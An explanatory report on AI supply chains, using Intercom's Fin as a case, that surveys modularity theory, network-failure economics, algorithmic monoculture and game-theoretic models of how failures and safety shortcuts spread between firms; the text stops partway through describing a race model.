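# Modular AI, dependence between firms, and how failures, competitive pressure and safety shortcuts spread

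## How AI products are assembled from other firms' parts

Companies seldom make an AI product alone. An online shop usually rents the automated assistant on its website from a software firm. The software firm rents a language model from the company that trained it, that company rents computers from a cloud provider, and the cloud provider buys chips. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *AI supply chain* for the network of organisations that contribute to AI products. One firm is *upstream* of another if it supplies an input that the other needs for its AI work, and the firm that receives the input is *downstream*. The terms are relative, so a cloud provider is downstream of the chipmaker and upstream of nearly everyone else.

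Modular design makes this division of labour possible. A *module* is a part of a system that a firm can design, replace or buy separately, because it connects to the rest of the system only through a fixed *interface*, the agreed rules by which modules exchange inputs and outputs. A wall socket is an interface. A kettle maker needs to know the voltage and the shape of the plug, but not how the power station works. A module that many firms use in their products is a *shared component*. The power station is also a shared component, and problems can start in such components.

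### A customer-service assistant, from the chips up

Companies subscribe to Fin, an AI agent that answers their customers' questions by chat, email, phone and text message. Its maker, long known as Intercom, is now also called Fin. Salesforce, a large business-software company, finished buying the firm on 10 September 2026. *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Fin has more than 30,000 customer companies, and the company says Fin resolves 76% of queries without a human.

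Fin, like any such product, depends on hardware. Language models mostly run on graphics processing units, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) reports that Nvidia dominates the market for these chips. Programmers send calculations to Nvidia's chips and get results back through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia bundles with them. A firm like Intercom doesn't have to handle any of this itself because it rents its computing from a cloud provider.

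Intercom's main cloud provider is Amazon Web Services (AWS). Intercom's *Subprocessors List* (2026), in force from 25 June, lists AWS as hosting, storing and processing customer data. For customers with standard US hosting, it also lists thirteen other outside firms, including PlanetScale for databases, Snowflake for data warehousing and Twilio for text messages and phone calls. Intercom hands almost everything to the cloud provider: the conversations, the subscribers' documents and much of the processing that Fin does with them.

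The next part is the base model, a large general-purpose model that other firms call or adapt. Intercom lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS as suppliers of AI processing. Intercom's software sends the customer's question and any background the model needs as text through an application programming interface (API), and the supplier's model returns an answer. Sher explains in *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for subscribers' legal and security staff, that any personal data in the customer's message also goes to the supplier, which may not keep it or train on it. The supplier also automatically checks incoming text for breaches of its acceptable-use policy, so Fin's use of the model is subject to the supplier's rules.

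Some of the firms on Intercom's list are connected to one another. Intercom can get Anthropic's models from Anthropic directly or through Bedrock, an AWS service that hosts other developers' models, and it can get OpenAI's models from OpenAI or through Microsoft. Anthropic itself ran on AWS and Google Cloud as of the July 2024 version of its *Subprocessor List*. If that is still true, Fin depends on AWS in two ways, because AWS hosts both Intercom and a firm that Intercom buys from.

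Intercom has changed the main model behind Fin twice. The original Fin ran on OpenAI's GPT. Fortune (2024) reported that the second version ran on Anthropic's Claude, which had done well on what Intercom called its "Torture Test", and that no particular fault had prompted the change. In March 2026 the company moved nearly all English-language chat and email conversations to its own model, Apex. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* described Apex as faster, cheaper and better at resolving queries than any model Intercom could buy. It added that Intercom remained a heavy customer of Anthropic, for other models inside Fin and for its engineers' coding.

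Apex is only partly Intercom's own work. It began as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Intercom trained it further on customer-service data. A spokesperson would not tell VentureBeat which open-weight model it was, so subscribers had a new upstream supplier whose name they did not know. Subscribers are also suppliers to Intercom, which trains its Fin models on anonymised customer data unless a subscriber opts out, so dependence runs in both directions. Intercom now sells other developers access to its models, as it announced in *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*, which puts it upstream of firms that may compete with it.

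Developers build products around a model using software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that they copy into their programs. According to LangChain's *Case Studies*, the support assistant at Klarna, a payments company, uses LangGraph, a framework from the software company LangChain, to route requests and handle different tasks. The program sends the library a request and gets back the next step to take. Because the buyer runs its own copy, a library keeps working when its supplier has an outage, but every copy also contains any flaws in the code.

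A general-purpose model has no information about a particular shop's returns policy, so Fin has to look it up. The subscriber supplies help articles, documents and past conversations. Intercom's software processes them into a searchable store, finds the passages relevant to a question, and gives them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the shop's article on refunds is two years out of date, Fin can give a fluent but wrong answer even if every bought-in part works as it should.

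The last layer consists of agent tools, which let the assistant act as well as talk. Fin connects to Stripe (payments), Shopify (online shops), Linear (project tracking) and Zapier (automation) through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI systems use to call outside software. According to Fin's *Stripe integration*, the assistant can read payment history, invoice details and renewal dates through the Stripe connection. It can also send instructions to issue a refund or cancel a subscription, so a mistake can cost someone money.

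No firm sees the whole system. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) illustrate this with a similar customer-service chatbot. The model's developer, the host, the firm that adds safety filters and company knowledge, and the user each control some components and can generally see only those. Testers who examine only the base model may miss what happens when it is combined with the other components.

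### Why firms buy parts

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single organisation, often a single researcher, used to handle every stage of building a machine-learning model, from data collection to final testing. Outsourcing began with data, when researchers shared public datasets and paid services to label examples. Later they learned to adapt existing models to new tasks instead of training new ones from scratch. After 2022, general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others made this the normal way for businesses to get AI.

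Firms can save money by buying parts of an AI product instead of building them. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, note that every layer of the supply chain requires a large investment before the first sale, while the cost per unit can fall as output grows. As an invented example, suppose a model costs $100 million to train. A firm that trains it only for its own use bears the whole cost. If 10,000 customers share the cost equally, each pays $10,000, plus the cost of running the model. Specialisation adds to the saving, because a company that only runs data centres or only labels data will tend to do it better than one that does it on the side.

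Using another firm's model also lets a company launch sooner. Intercom released an AI agent built on GPT and first used its own model for the agent's central task about three years later. By then it had an AI group of 60 people and a large store of customer-service records, and it still started from a model that someone else had trained. If Intercom had delayed its launch until it had its own model, its rivals would have had a head start of about three years.

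Firms that buy components to save money also tend to choose the same suppliers as everyone else, because the largest supplier can spread its costs over the most customers. This pull towards shared components exists even when every firm chooses carefully. Measuring how concentrated each layer has become requires field data.

### Three kinds of dependence

People who say modular AI makes firms "more dependent" often mean something different from those who say it makes them "more independent", and both can be right about the same firm.

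One kind of dependence is the need to coordinate designs. If a change in one part forces changes in all the others, the firms that make the parts have to consult each other constantly. Fixed interfaces reduce this need, as described in the formal theory of modules. For example, when Intercom replaced GPT with Claude in Fin, and later Claude with Apex, subscribers did not have to rewrite their help articles for each new model.

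AI components are only partly modular. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, with AI components, which mix more like a "blended soup". When a developer trains an existing model further on new data, the result is a single set of parameters. Nobody can extract the original model from it or say with confidence which behaviours came from the original and which from the new training. AI interfaces also fix the form of answers much more firmly than their content. A provider can change the model behind an API without breaking any technical rule of the interface, and the downstream product may then behave differently.

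*Common exposure* is a different kind of dependence, in which the same fault would directly hit several firms because they all use the same component. The firms need not deal with each other. A bicycle shop and a bank that both subscribe to Fin have a common exposure to Fin, and probably neither knows that the other subscribes. A clean interface does not help them here, and it may be the reason they are exposed, because it makes it easy for thousands of firms to plug in the same module.

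Firms also depend on their suppliers' prices and terms. Frost and colleagues observe that the largest AI firms can now set the terms on which others get critical inputs. At the lower layers, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, cloud providers charge fees for moving data out and restrict customers with proprietary software, and programmers who have built on CUDA face high costs if they switch to another maker's chips. Firms can also pass suppliers' terms on to their own customers, as Intercom has done with certain conditions from its model suppliers, according to Sher's guide. A product's supplier can also change after customers have chosen it. About 30,000 companies that chose Fin from Intercom now get it from Salesforce.

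*Substitutability*, meaning how quickly and cheaply a buyer can replace a component with another supplier's, protects the buyer against bad terms. Fin seems well protected at the model layer, but its maker, Intercom, is a well-funded software company that, unlike a bicycle shop, has its own AI researchers and its own tests for comparing models. A list of suppliers can also overstate substitutability. Intercom could escape an outage at Anthropic's own service by switching to Bedrock, but it would still be running Anthropic's model, with whatever faults that model has.

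### Common exposure and cascades

A *cascade* is a failure or change that passes from one firm to the next, each step causing the following one. News reports and research papers alike often use the word for any large failure that involves several firms, which blurs an important difference. (Neumann and Singh use "cascade" in yet another sense, for the way components inside an AI system influence each other's behaviour.)

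Firms whose assistants rely on the same hosted model have a common exposure. If the model fails for an afternoon, all of those assistants stop answering. A bicycle shop's assistant and a bank's would both fail because of the model, so repairing one would do nothing for the other. In a cascade, one firm's failure causes another's. For example, a faulty assistant at a retailer might approve thousands of refunds that it should have refused, leaving the retailer unable to pay its warehouse and the warehouse unable to pay its delivery firm. The delivery firm may not use AI at all, and it would have been fine if the warehouse had kept more money in the bank.

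If a firm in the middle of a cascade had kept working, the firms after it would have been spared. With common exposure, the other firms would have failed anyway, because the failure does not pass from one firm to the next. This test distinguishes the two, which need different remedies. Firms can reduce common exposure by using different components, and each can help limit a cascade by keeping some slack, such as cash, spare capacity or human staff who can take over the queue.

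A single event can involve both a cascade and a common exposure. If an AWS outage stopped Fin, and the staff of thousands of subscribers were then overwhelmed, the failure would have cascaded from AWS through Fin to each subscriber, and the subscribers would have had a common exposure to Fin. If Fin does depend on AWS in two places, the outage could also affect Intercom directly and through Anthropic at the same time.

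### How a safety shortcut can spread

A *safety shortcut* is a test, safeguard or delay that a firm skips to save time or money. Unlike an outage, it may go unnoticed outside the firm for a long time. It can affect other firms in three ways.

*Inheritance* means that the shortcut's effects reach downstream products because the flawed component is built into them. If the developer of an open-weight model never tested whether it gives dangerous medical advice, a support assistant trained from that model may give such advice. The downstream firm cannot always fix the flaw. Hopkins and colleagues define a condition in which no change a downstream developer makes to its own step can undo the effect of a change upstream. The developer can then only accept the flaw or find another supplier.

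With *reliance*, a firm does less safety work because it assumes that another firm in the chain has done it or will do it. This can happen even when the component is sound. It could happen with Fin, because several firms share the safety work. Model suppliers screen incoming text, and Intercom tests models and adds its own safeguards. Under Sher's guide, subscribers are responsible for testing Fin's training before switching it on and for judging whether their intended use is appropriate. These duties cover a good deal on paper, but a small retailer might well see well-known suppliers upstream and assume that one of them has done the checks. Terms of service do not show whether firms actually do this, so the question has to be studied empirically.

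*Imitation*, where a firm takes a shortcut because a rival has taken one, needs no supply relationship. If one seller of support agents halves its testing period and ships a month earlier, a competitor may feel it has to do the same, even if the two share no supplier. Modular design could still contribute indirectly. In its post on Apex, the company warned that with the same off-the-shelf model as everyone else "you have no durable differentiation". Firms that cannot compete on the quality of the model might try to get to market first. They could equally compete on reliability, and a buyer who has had a bad experience with unauthorised refunds might pay for it.

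Modular design reduces the need to coordinate designs, but it may also expose more firms to the same failures and make them more dependent on suppliers' terms. Evidence is needed to show which effect is larger. Thirty thousand companies that share one assistant can all suffer from one bad update. If each had written its own, the failures would have come separately, but there might have been many more of them, and most of the companies could not have afforded a 60-person AI group to fix them.

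## Theory of modular design and of failure in networks

Engineers and economists had a theory of modules long before anyone sold AI components. It was mostly optimistic, holding that a system built from modules keeps problems close to where they start. Economists who study networks of suppliers are more pessimistic. Both groups can be right, because separating modules does not protect them when something they all depend on fails.

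### How modules contain trouble

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds a watch in one go, and whenever the phone rings the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten blocks into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so a phone call costs only a few minutes' work. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part, Tempus completes about 44 watches in a million attempts, while Hora completes nine out of ten blocks. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (That is somewhat high, because it charges Hora five parts' work for every attempt, although most attempts run to the full ten. A stricter count gives about 2,000, which would still have closed the shop.)

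Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly across subsystems. An example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. A few hours after someone heats one cubicle, its whole room is warm, but the room next door has barely changed. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it responds only to their overall state.

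Two firms that deal with each other through a narrow interface are like two such rooms. A bug in a payment company's scheduling code need not affect a support-software company the same day, but over a year the payment company's prices and reliability will. The argument depends on the links between rooms being weak, and Simon noticed that household consumption is a strong link in the economy, since it affects most industries at once. A component that thousands of firms use is a similarly strong link.

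Simon described systems that happen to be nearly decomposable. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas gave programmers a way to design such systems. His rule, *information hiding*, is that each module should hide one design decision that is likely to change. The paper compares two designs for a program that makes an index. In the first, the modules follow the steps of the job and all rely on how the lines of text are stored in memory, so changing the storage would mean revising every module. In the second, only one module depends on how the lines are stored, and the others get the characters they need through it, so a programmer would revise only that module. This suggests a practical way to test whether a system is modular, by listing the changes that are likely to happen and counting how many modules each would affect.

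The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark put a value on this freedom in their book *Design Rules* (2000) and in a shorter paper, *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002). The paper distinguishes visible modules, which contain the *design rules* that everyone else must follow, from hidden modules, whose designers can change what they like within those rules. A designer can replace a hidden module with a better one, but doesn't have to if the new one is worse. This freedom is valuable in the same way as a financial option, which gives its holder a right without an obligation.

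Suppose a new version of a module is equally likely to be worth $10,000 more or $10,000 less than the old one. A firm that has to accept it gains nothing on average. A firm that can test it and keep the old version if the new one is worse gains $5,000 on average, before the cost of the test. If the difference were $20,000 either way, the average gain would be $10,000, so greater uncertainty makes the option to keep the old version more valuable. Splitting the system into modules that can be chosen separately also adds value. With four such modules, a firm that can choose each one separately gains $20,000 on average, but a firm that must accept or reject all four together gains only $7,500, because it sometimes has to reject good modules along with bad ones.

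Clark and Baldwin subtract the costs of creating a modular design and running experiments from the design's value, so modularity is not always worth its cost. Visibility also matters, because replacing a module that sets the rules for others means redesigning those modules too. For AI products, it also matters who holds the option to replace a module. Intercom held it when it compared models and moved Fin from GPT to Claude. When a provider updates a hosted model, the provider holds the option, and customers get the new version even if it doesn't suit them.

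### How reuse creates common exposure

Standard interfaces and economies of scale draw firms towards the same suppliers. Careful testing does too, because firms that run similar tests on the same few candidates will mostly choose the same one.

Suppose 100 firms each depend on a supplier that has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and each firm fails if its supplier does. With one supplier for all of them, the average number of failures is one firm a month. It is also one if ten independent suppliers serve ten firms each. The difference is in how the failures arrive. With ten suppliers, at least 50 firms fail together only if at least five suppliers fail in the same month. There are 252 ways to pick five suppliers out of ten, and the chance that exactly those five fail is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, which gives about 2.4 in 100 million. (Six or more failures add almost nothing.)

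| Arrangement for 100 firms | Average number failing | Chance that any firm fails | Chance that at least 50 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent suppliers | 1 | 9.6% | about 2 in 100 million |
| Ten suppliers, half of whose failures come from one shared cloud provider | 1 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| A separate system for each firm | 1 | 63% | practically zero |

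With a single supplier, nothing goes wrong at any firm in 99 months out of 100, whereas with separate systems some firm is in trouble in many months. Which arrangement is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If 50 simultaneous failures do 50 times the damage of one, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. Simultaneous failures will often do more damage than that, because customers can't turn to a rival that is also down, and every firm wants the same emergency staff on the same day.

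Ten suppliers offer much less protection if they all depend on the same supplier. In the third row of the table, half of each supplier's failures come from one shared cloud provider, and the chance of a mass failure is about 200,000 times higher than if the suppliers failed independently. The number of companies in a market is therefore a poor measure of protection until someone has traced what those companies depend on.

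Training data can link suppliers in the same way. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing on the same inputs. When errors come from chance in the training process, such as random starting values, the probability that all the models fail together shrinks exponentially with the number of training runs, provided the training method meets a certain stability condition. Other errors come from gaps in the data, which repeated training on the same dataset cannot fix. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to some unusual but well-qualified group, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and every model trained on such a sample may reject the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Experiments are needed to measure how closely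 the errors of commercial models match.

### Why shocks to single firms may not average out

Economists used to think that trouble at individual firms could not matter much to a whole economy, because one firm's good month would offset another's bad one. If an economy has *n* equal and independent sectors, the typical swing in total output shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 100 sectors, the swing is a tenth of what it would be with one, and with 10,000 it is a hundredth.

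*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows when shocks to individual sectors fail to average out across the economy. It models each sector as buying inputs from others in fixed shares of its spending, and compares networks of different shapes. If every sector relies equally on all the others, shocks average out as fast as they would if the sectors were unconnected. If one sector is the only supplier of all the rest, forming a star-shaped network, shocks do not average out at all. The difference depends on how much more of the economy a few sectors supply than others do, not on the number of links.

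As a rough example, suppose each firm's output depends half on its own luck and half on a common supplier's, and each kind of luck typically swings by 10%. With 100 firms, the effects of the firms' own luck nearly cancel out, but the supplier's luck still makes total output swing by about 5%. The swing is about the same with 10,000 firms.

Acemoglu and colleagues give two reasons why shocks to individual sectors can be slow to average out across an economy, corresponding to common exposure and cascades. A sector may directly supply unusually many customers, or it may supply the suppliers of many customers, so that trouble passes down a chain. Because of these chains, two economies with the same distribution of direct customers across sectors can differ a good deal in how much they fluctuate. They also recall that Ford's chief executive asked the US Senate in November 2008 to help General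 Motors and Chrysler, Ford's rivals. Ford feared a cascade even though it did not buy from either company. The three shared many suppliers and dealers, and Ford expected the collapse of either rival to severely disrupt its production within days or even hours.

Using 1997 data on 474 US industries, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that volatility falls more slowly than *n* to the power 0.15, instead of the 0.5 in the averaging argument. Very roughly, 474 independent industries would shrink the swings about 22-fold, while the actual network would shrink them about 2.5-fold. These data are old and cover the whole economy, but an industry in which most firms get their computing from a few cloud providers, and those providers get most of their chips from Nvidia, looks much more like the star than the balanced network.

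In the model, a supplier that becomes 2% less productive makes its customers somewhat less productive. The model has no sudden breakdowns, such as a production line stopping because a single part is missing.

### How a supply network can collapse suddenly

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, study products that cannot be made if any input is missing. In their model, every firm needs several customised inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. Any link between a firm and a supplier may fail at random, for example because of a late delivery, a strike or a misunderstood specification. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce.

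Suppose a firm has two inputs and two possible suppliers for each. A link works with probability *x*, and a supplier can produce with probability *r*.

- One particular supplier delivers with probability *xr*.
- Both suppliers of an input let the firm down with probability (1 − *xr*)².
- The firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)².
- It gets both inputs with probability (1 − (1 − *xr*)²)².

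In a very long chain the firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so its own chance of producing is also *r*, and

*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)²)².

The equation always has the solution *r* = 0, in which nobody can produce because nobody's suppliers can. Substituting *y* for *xr* gives the other solutions, which satisfy *x* = 1 / (*y*(2 − *y*)²). The right-hand side has a minimum of 27/32, or about 0.844, at *y* = 2/3, where *r* is 64/81, or about 0.79. If the reliability of links, *x*, falls even slightly below this minimum, the only solution left is *r* = 0, and the share of working firms drops from 79% to zero.

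The threshold falls when each input has more possible suppliers and rises when each product needs more inputs. Suppose the model has five stages, two inputs at each stage, and links that work 99% of the time. A firm with one supplier per input can produce only if all 62 links above it work, which happens 54% of the time. With two suppliers per input, it can produce 99.98% of the time.

The sudden collapse depends on strong assumptions, above all that chains are very deep and that nobody can quickly replace a customised input on the open market. AI chains are short, with perhaps four or five stages between the chip and the shop with a support assistant. If the same formula is applied five times, starting from inputs that are always available, *r* is about 0.90 when links work 85% of the time and 0.87 when they work 84% of the time, although the threshold lies between the two. *r* still falls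 steeply as links become less reliable, reaching 0.47 at 75%, but there is no sudden drop. The speed of replacement also varies by layer. A firm that has already tested a second model may switch in minutes, but one that has trained its own product from a particular model may need months.

Elliott and colleagues also assume that links fail independently and that firms draw on an unlimited pool of small suppliers, so no supplier is important to everyone. Their model therefore leaves out the kind of common exposure that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. A real AI supply chain can suffer from both this exposure and the failures that Elliott and colleagues model.

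The most worrying result is that, across a range of costs and profits, firms in the model stop investing in the reliability of their links exactly at the threshold. A planner acting for society would never stop there, because just above the threshold a little extra spending does enormous good. But each firm weighs the spending against its own profit and ignores the benefit to its customers' customers. The resulting network copes well with isolated failures and looks healthy until something such as a credit squeeze or a pandemic makes all the links slightly worse at once. When firms differ, one fragile product makes every product that depends on it fragile too.

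### How a better shared model can make everyone worse off

In the theories discussed so far, losses start with a failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that firms can also lose from sharing a model that works as intended and is more accurate than what each firm had before.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the second name on that list, without the benefit of an independent ranking.

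The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list must be better, on average, than the second, so that a new independent ranking is useful. Second, a firm hiring second must do better when the first firm is less accurate, and so more likely to have left a good candidate behind. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used human recruiters.

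The proof gradually raises the algorithm's accuracy. When the algorithm is only as accurate as a recruiter, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own recruiters, because an independent opinion is valuable. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either, but by the second condition it does worse than it would if both firms used recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms choose it, and both still do worse than if they had kept their recruiters.

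As a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one of three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. Rankings of the candidates follow one of the standard models in the paper, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both firms use recruiters, each can expect a hire worth 6.21. If one firm switches to the algorithm, it can expect 6.38 and its rival 6.14. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both firms with 6.18, less than when they both used recruiters.

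That loss is small, as are the losses in the paper's own examples, which are about 4% in one case with two firms and 0.551 instead of 0.552 per firm in a case with three. But if some candidates would cost a firm more than they produce, the loss can turn an overall gain into an overall loss. The effect disappears when the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, and it never occurs under Plackett–Luce, another common ranking model. With 15 candidates and a certain pattern of errors, a firm can even do better by using the same list as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

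Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further in defending monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without under any system, in reply to the many critics who fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. With three candidates, two jobs and rankings drawn at random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out whether or not the firms share a ranking. They find the objection that a single algorithm wastes information more convincing, but point out that firms could combine many algorithms into one and share it. The combined algorithm could match or beat the separate ones, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

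The theorem also applies to fewer AI products than its title might suggest, because it concerns firms that choose from the same limited pool, such as applicants or borrowers. One shop's assistant can answer a question about refunds correctly without preventing another shop's assistant from giving the same answer. For most customer-service software, the dangers of a shared model are therefore outages and shared flaws, not the loss Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

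### Whether AI components are modular at all

The case for modules assumed that they hide what is inside them, but Hopkins and colleagues doubt that AI components do. They draw an AI supply chain as a graph in which each node is a model or dataset, and an arrow runs from each component to whatever a developer makes from it. They call a chain non-modular if two different sets of upstream choices could have produced a final product with the same behaviour. Engineers often can't trace a model's misbehaviour to the dataset or training step that caused it, the way they could trace a fault in a watch to the broken block.

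The graph also makes it easier to see which dependencies a firm doesn't know about. Firms usually know their direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers' suppliers, and little beyond that. Suppose a company adapts a base model using a dataset it has bought, and doesn't know that the dataset includes material on which the base model was already trained. The product may be overconfident on that material, and the company has no reason to check. Hopkins and colleagues call this a hidden interaction. Each component might pass its own tests, because the fault comes from a connection between them that nobody has recorded. Simon's example of the rooms doesn't allow for such connections. The graph can also contain loops, because developers train new models on web text that older models wrote, so a downstream fault can spread back upstream.

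Information gets less accurate as it passes along the chain. In one case study by Hopkins and colleagues, a hiring tool relies on other firms' software to read and process applications, and its maker must explain each decision by combining its suppliers' explanations with its own. They prove that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data. The longer and wider the chain, the further the combined explanation diverged from one made with access to the whole system. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to get a different decision. The size of the effect in these toy networks may not carry over to commercial systems, but the cause would, because each firm builds its explanation on approximations it cannot check.

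Their other case study suggests that downstream firms are not entirely stuck with upstream choices. They looked at base models trained to satisfy a fairness requirement, for instance that the output should not vary with an applicant's sex. A downstream developer who adapted such a model could undo the requirement, but had to give up something else it wanted, such as accuracy. So a good property built into the base model may not survive adaptation, and a downstream developer may be worse off because of a choice it never made, even when it can reverse that choice.

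By Parnas's test, how modular an AI product is varies by layer. If a cloud provider replaces its disks, its customers need not change anything. The interface to a payment service hides the service's workings about as well as ordinary software does. A hosted language model is in between, because a company can swap it without rewriting its program but may have to redo its instructions to the model and all its tests. A model that a firm has trained further is hardly a module. AI products therefore have interfaces that are standard enough for thousands of firms to share a component, but that often don't stop the component's flaws from affecting the rest of the product.

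### When modules lower total risk and when they raise it

A shared module can lower risk by being more reliable than what firms would build themselves. How much more reliable it has to be depends on the harm that simultaneous failures do. In the example of the 100 firms, suppose that systems they built themselves would each fail 5% of the time, independently. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, a shared supplier that fails 1% of the time cuts average harm by four-fifths. If harm instead grows with the square of the number, ten firms failing together do 100 times the damage of one. The in-house systems then cause about 30 units of harm a month on average, and the shared supplier causes 100. For sharing to be safer, the supplier would have to fail less than 0.3% of the time, about one-seventeenth as often as each in-house system.

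Ten suppliers that each fail independently 1% of the time would cause about 11 units, less than either alternative. So the safest of these arrangements is also modular, but with several suppliers whose failures are independent. If half of those failures came from a common cloud provider, the total would rise to about 55 units, more than if every firm had built its own.

Even in a concentrated market, firms can withstand a supplier's failure if they can switch to another before their cash or their staff's patience runs out. The new supplier also needs enough spare capacity. If 100 firms all name the same backup, they may overload it when the first supplier fails. Switching only helps with faults that somebody notices, and even then it may not remove them. A firm that has trained its own model from a flawed base will still have the flaw after it leaves the supplier.

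## Strategic models of competition and safety effort

A careful firm can still suffer from a partner's carelessness, and it can lose business to a rival that skips its tests. How much care is worthwhile for a firm therefore depends on what other firms do, and those firms face the same choice. Game theorists study such choices with models small enough to solve by hand. Depending on the model, one firm's caution makes other firms either more or less careful.

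### A precaution that pays only if others take it

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London.

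Two companies whose AI agents send each other files are in a similar position. Say that a malicious file could wipe out a company's records, at a cost of 1,000. A company that doesn't screen files from outside has a 10% chance of losing its records to one of them, and a 30% chance of passing one on that wipes out its partner's records. Screening costs 85. It stops everything that arrives from outside, but each company trusts files from its partner and lets them through. The expected costs to a company are:

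| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Company screens | 85 | 85 + 300 = 385 |
| Company does not screen | 100 | 100 + 270 = 370 |

(The 270 is 30% of 1,000, in the 90% of cases where the company still has records to lose.)

If the partner screens, spending 85 on screening saves a company 100. If the partner doesn't, the same 85 saves only 70, because in 30% of cases the partner's file would have wiped the records anyway. So each company should screen only if it expects the other to. This gives two stable outcomes (*Nash equilibria*), in which neither company gains by changing its choice alone. Each company's cost is 85 if both screen and 370 if neither does.

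Kunreuther and Heal distinguish this from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. The companies would face a prisoner's dilemma if screening cost 110, because neither would screen whatever the other did, although both would be much better off if both did. If screening cost 60, both would do it without encouragement. If it costs between 70 and 100, the companies have no conflict of interest, and each only needs to be confident that the other will screen. At a cost of 85, a fine of slightly more than 15 for not screening would be enough to make both screen, and neither would have to pay it. An industry association could also tell its members to refuse files from companies that don't screen. Making careless companies pay for their partners' losses would work too, but it requires finding out where the damage started, which took experts many months in the Pan Am case.

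The result depends on the loss happening only once. If every malicious file did another 1,000 of damage, screening would save 100 whatever the partner did. The model therefore suits bankruptcies and leaked secrets better than it suits a chatbot's wrong answers, each of which affects a different customer.

How much unprotected neighbours reduce the value of a precaution also depends on whether the danger can strike more than once. A computer virus can, because it copies itself. If each unprotected company has a 10% chance of infecting each of the others, a precaution that would save an isolated company 100 is worth only 35 to a company with ten unprotected neighbours, and about 0.5 to one with fifty. A bomb explodes only once, so the more airlines there are, the less likely a given bag is to reach any particular one. If a careless airline had the same 10% chance of passing a bomb on, the precaution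 would still be worth about 90. Malicious instructions that spread from one company's AI agents to another's would behave like the virus.

Real companies also differ in what precautions cost them, which Heal and Kunreuther (2003) allow for in *You Only Die Once*. A single company can then start a cascade, in this case a welcome one. Here are four companies in the virus example, none of them protected at the start:

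| Company | Cost of protection | Others still unprotected | Value of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 3 | 73 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 81 |
| C | 88 | 1 | 90 |
| D | 95 | 0 | 100 |

A protects itself even though nobody else has. That makes protection worthwhile for B, then for C, then for D. If protection cost A 75 instead of 70, nobody would protect itself first, and all four could stay unprotected indefinitely. Heal and Kunreuther conclude that persuading a few well-placed firms may substitute for persuading everyone.

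### How shortcuts spread in a race

The companies in these examples aren't rivals, and none of them loses sales by being careful. In a race, a firm that takes more care falls behind. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019) models firms that compete to dominate a field of AI.

Two firms race over a number of rounds, and each plays either safe or unsafe in every round. Safe play costs money, while unsafe play is free and *s* times as fast. At *s* = 1.5, a firm that always plays unsafe finishes a 100-round race in 67 rounds. The firms divide a small income in each round according to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. An unsafe firm may be caught and lose that round's income. A disaster may also destroy everything it has earned, with probability *p* if it always plays unsafe and half that if it plays unsafe half the time.

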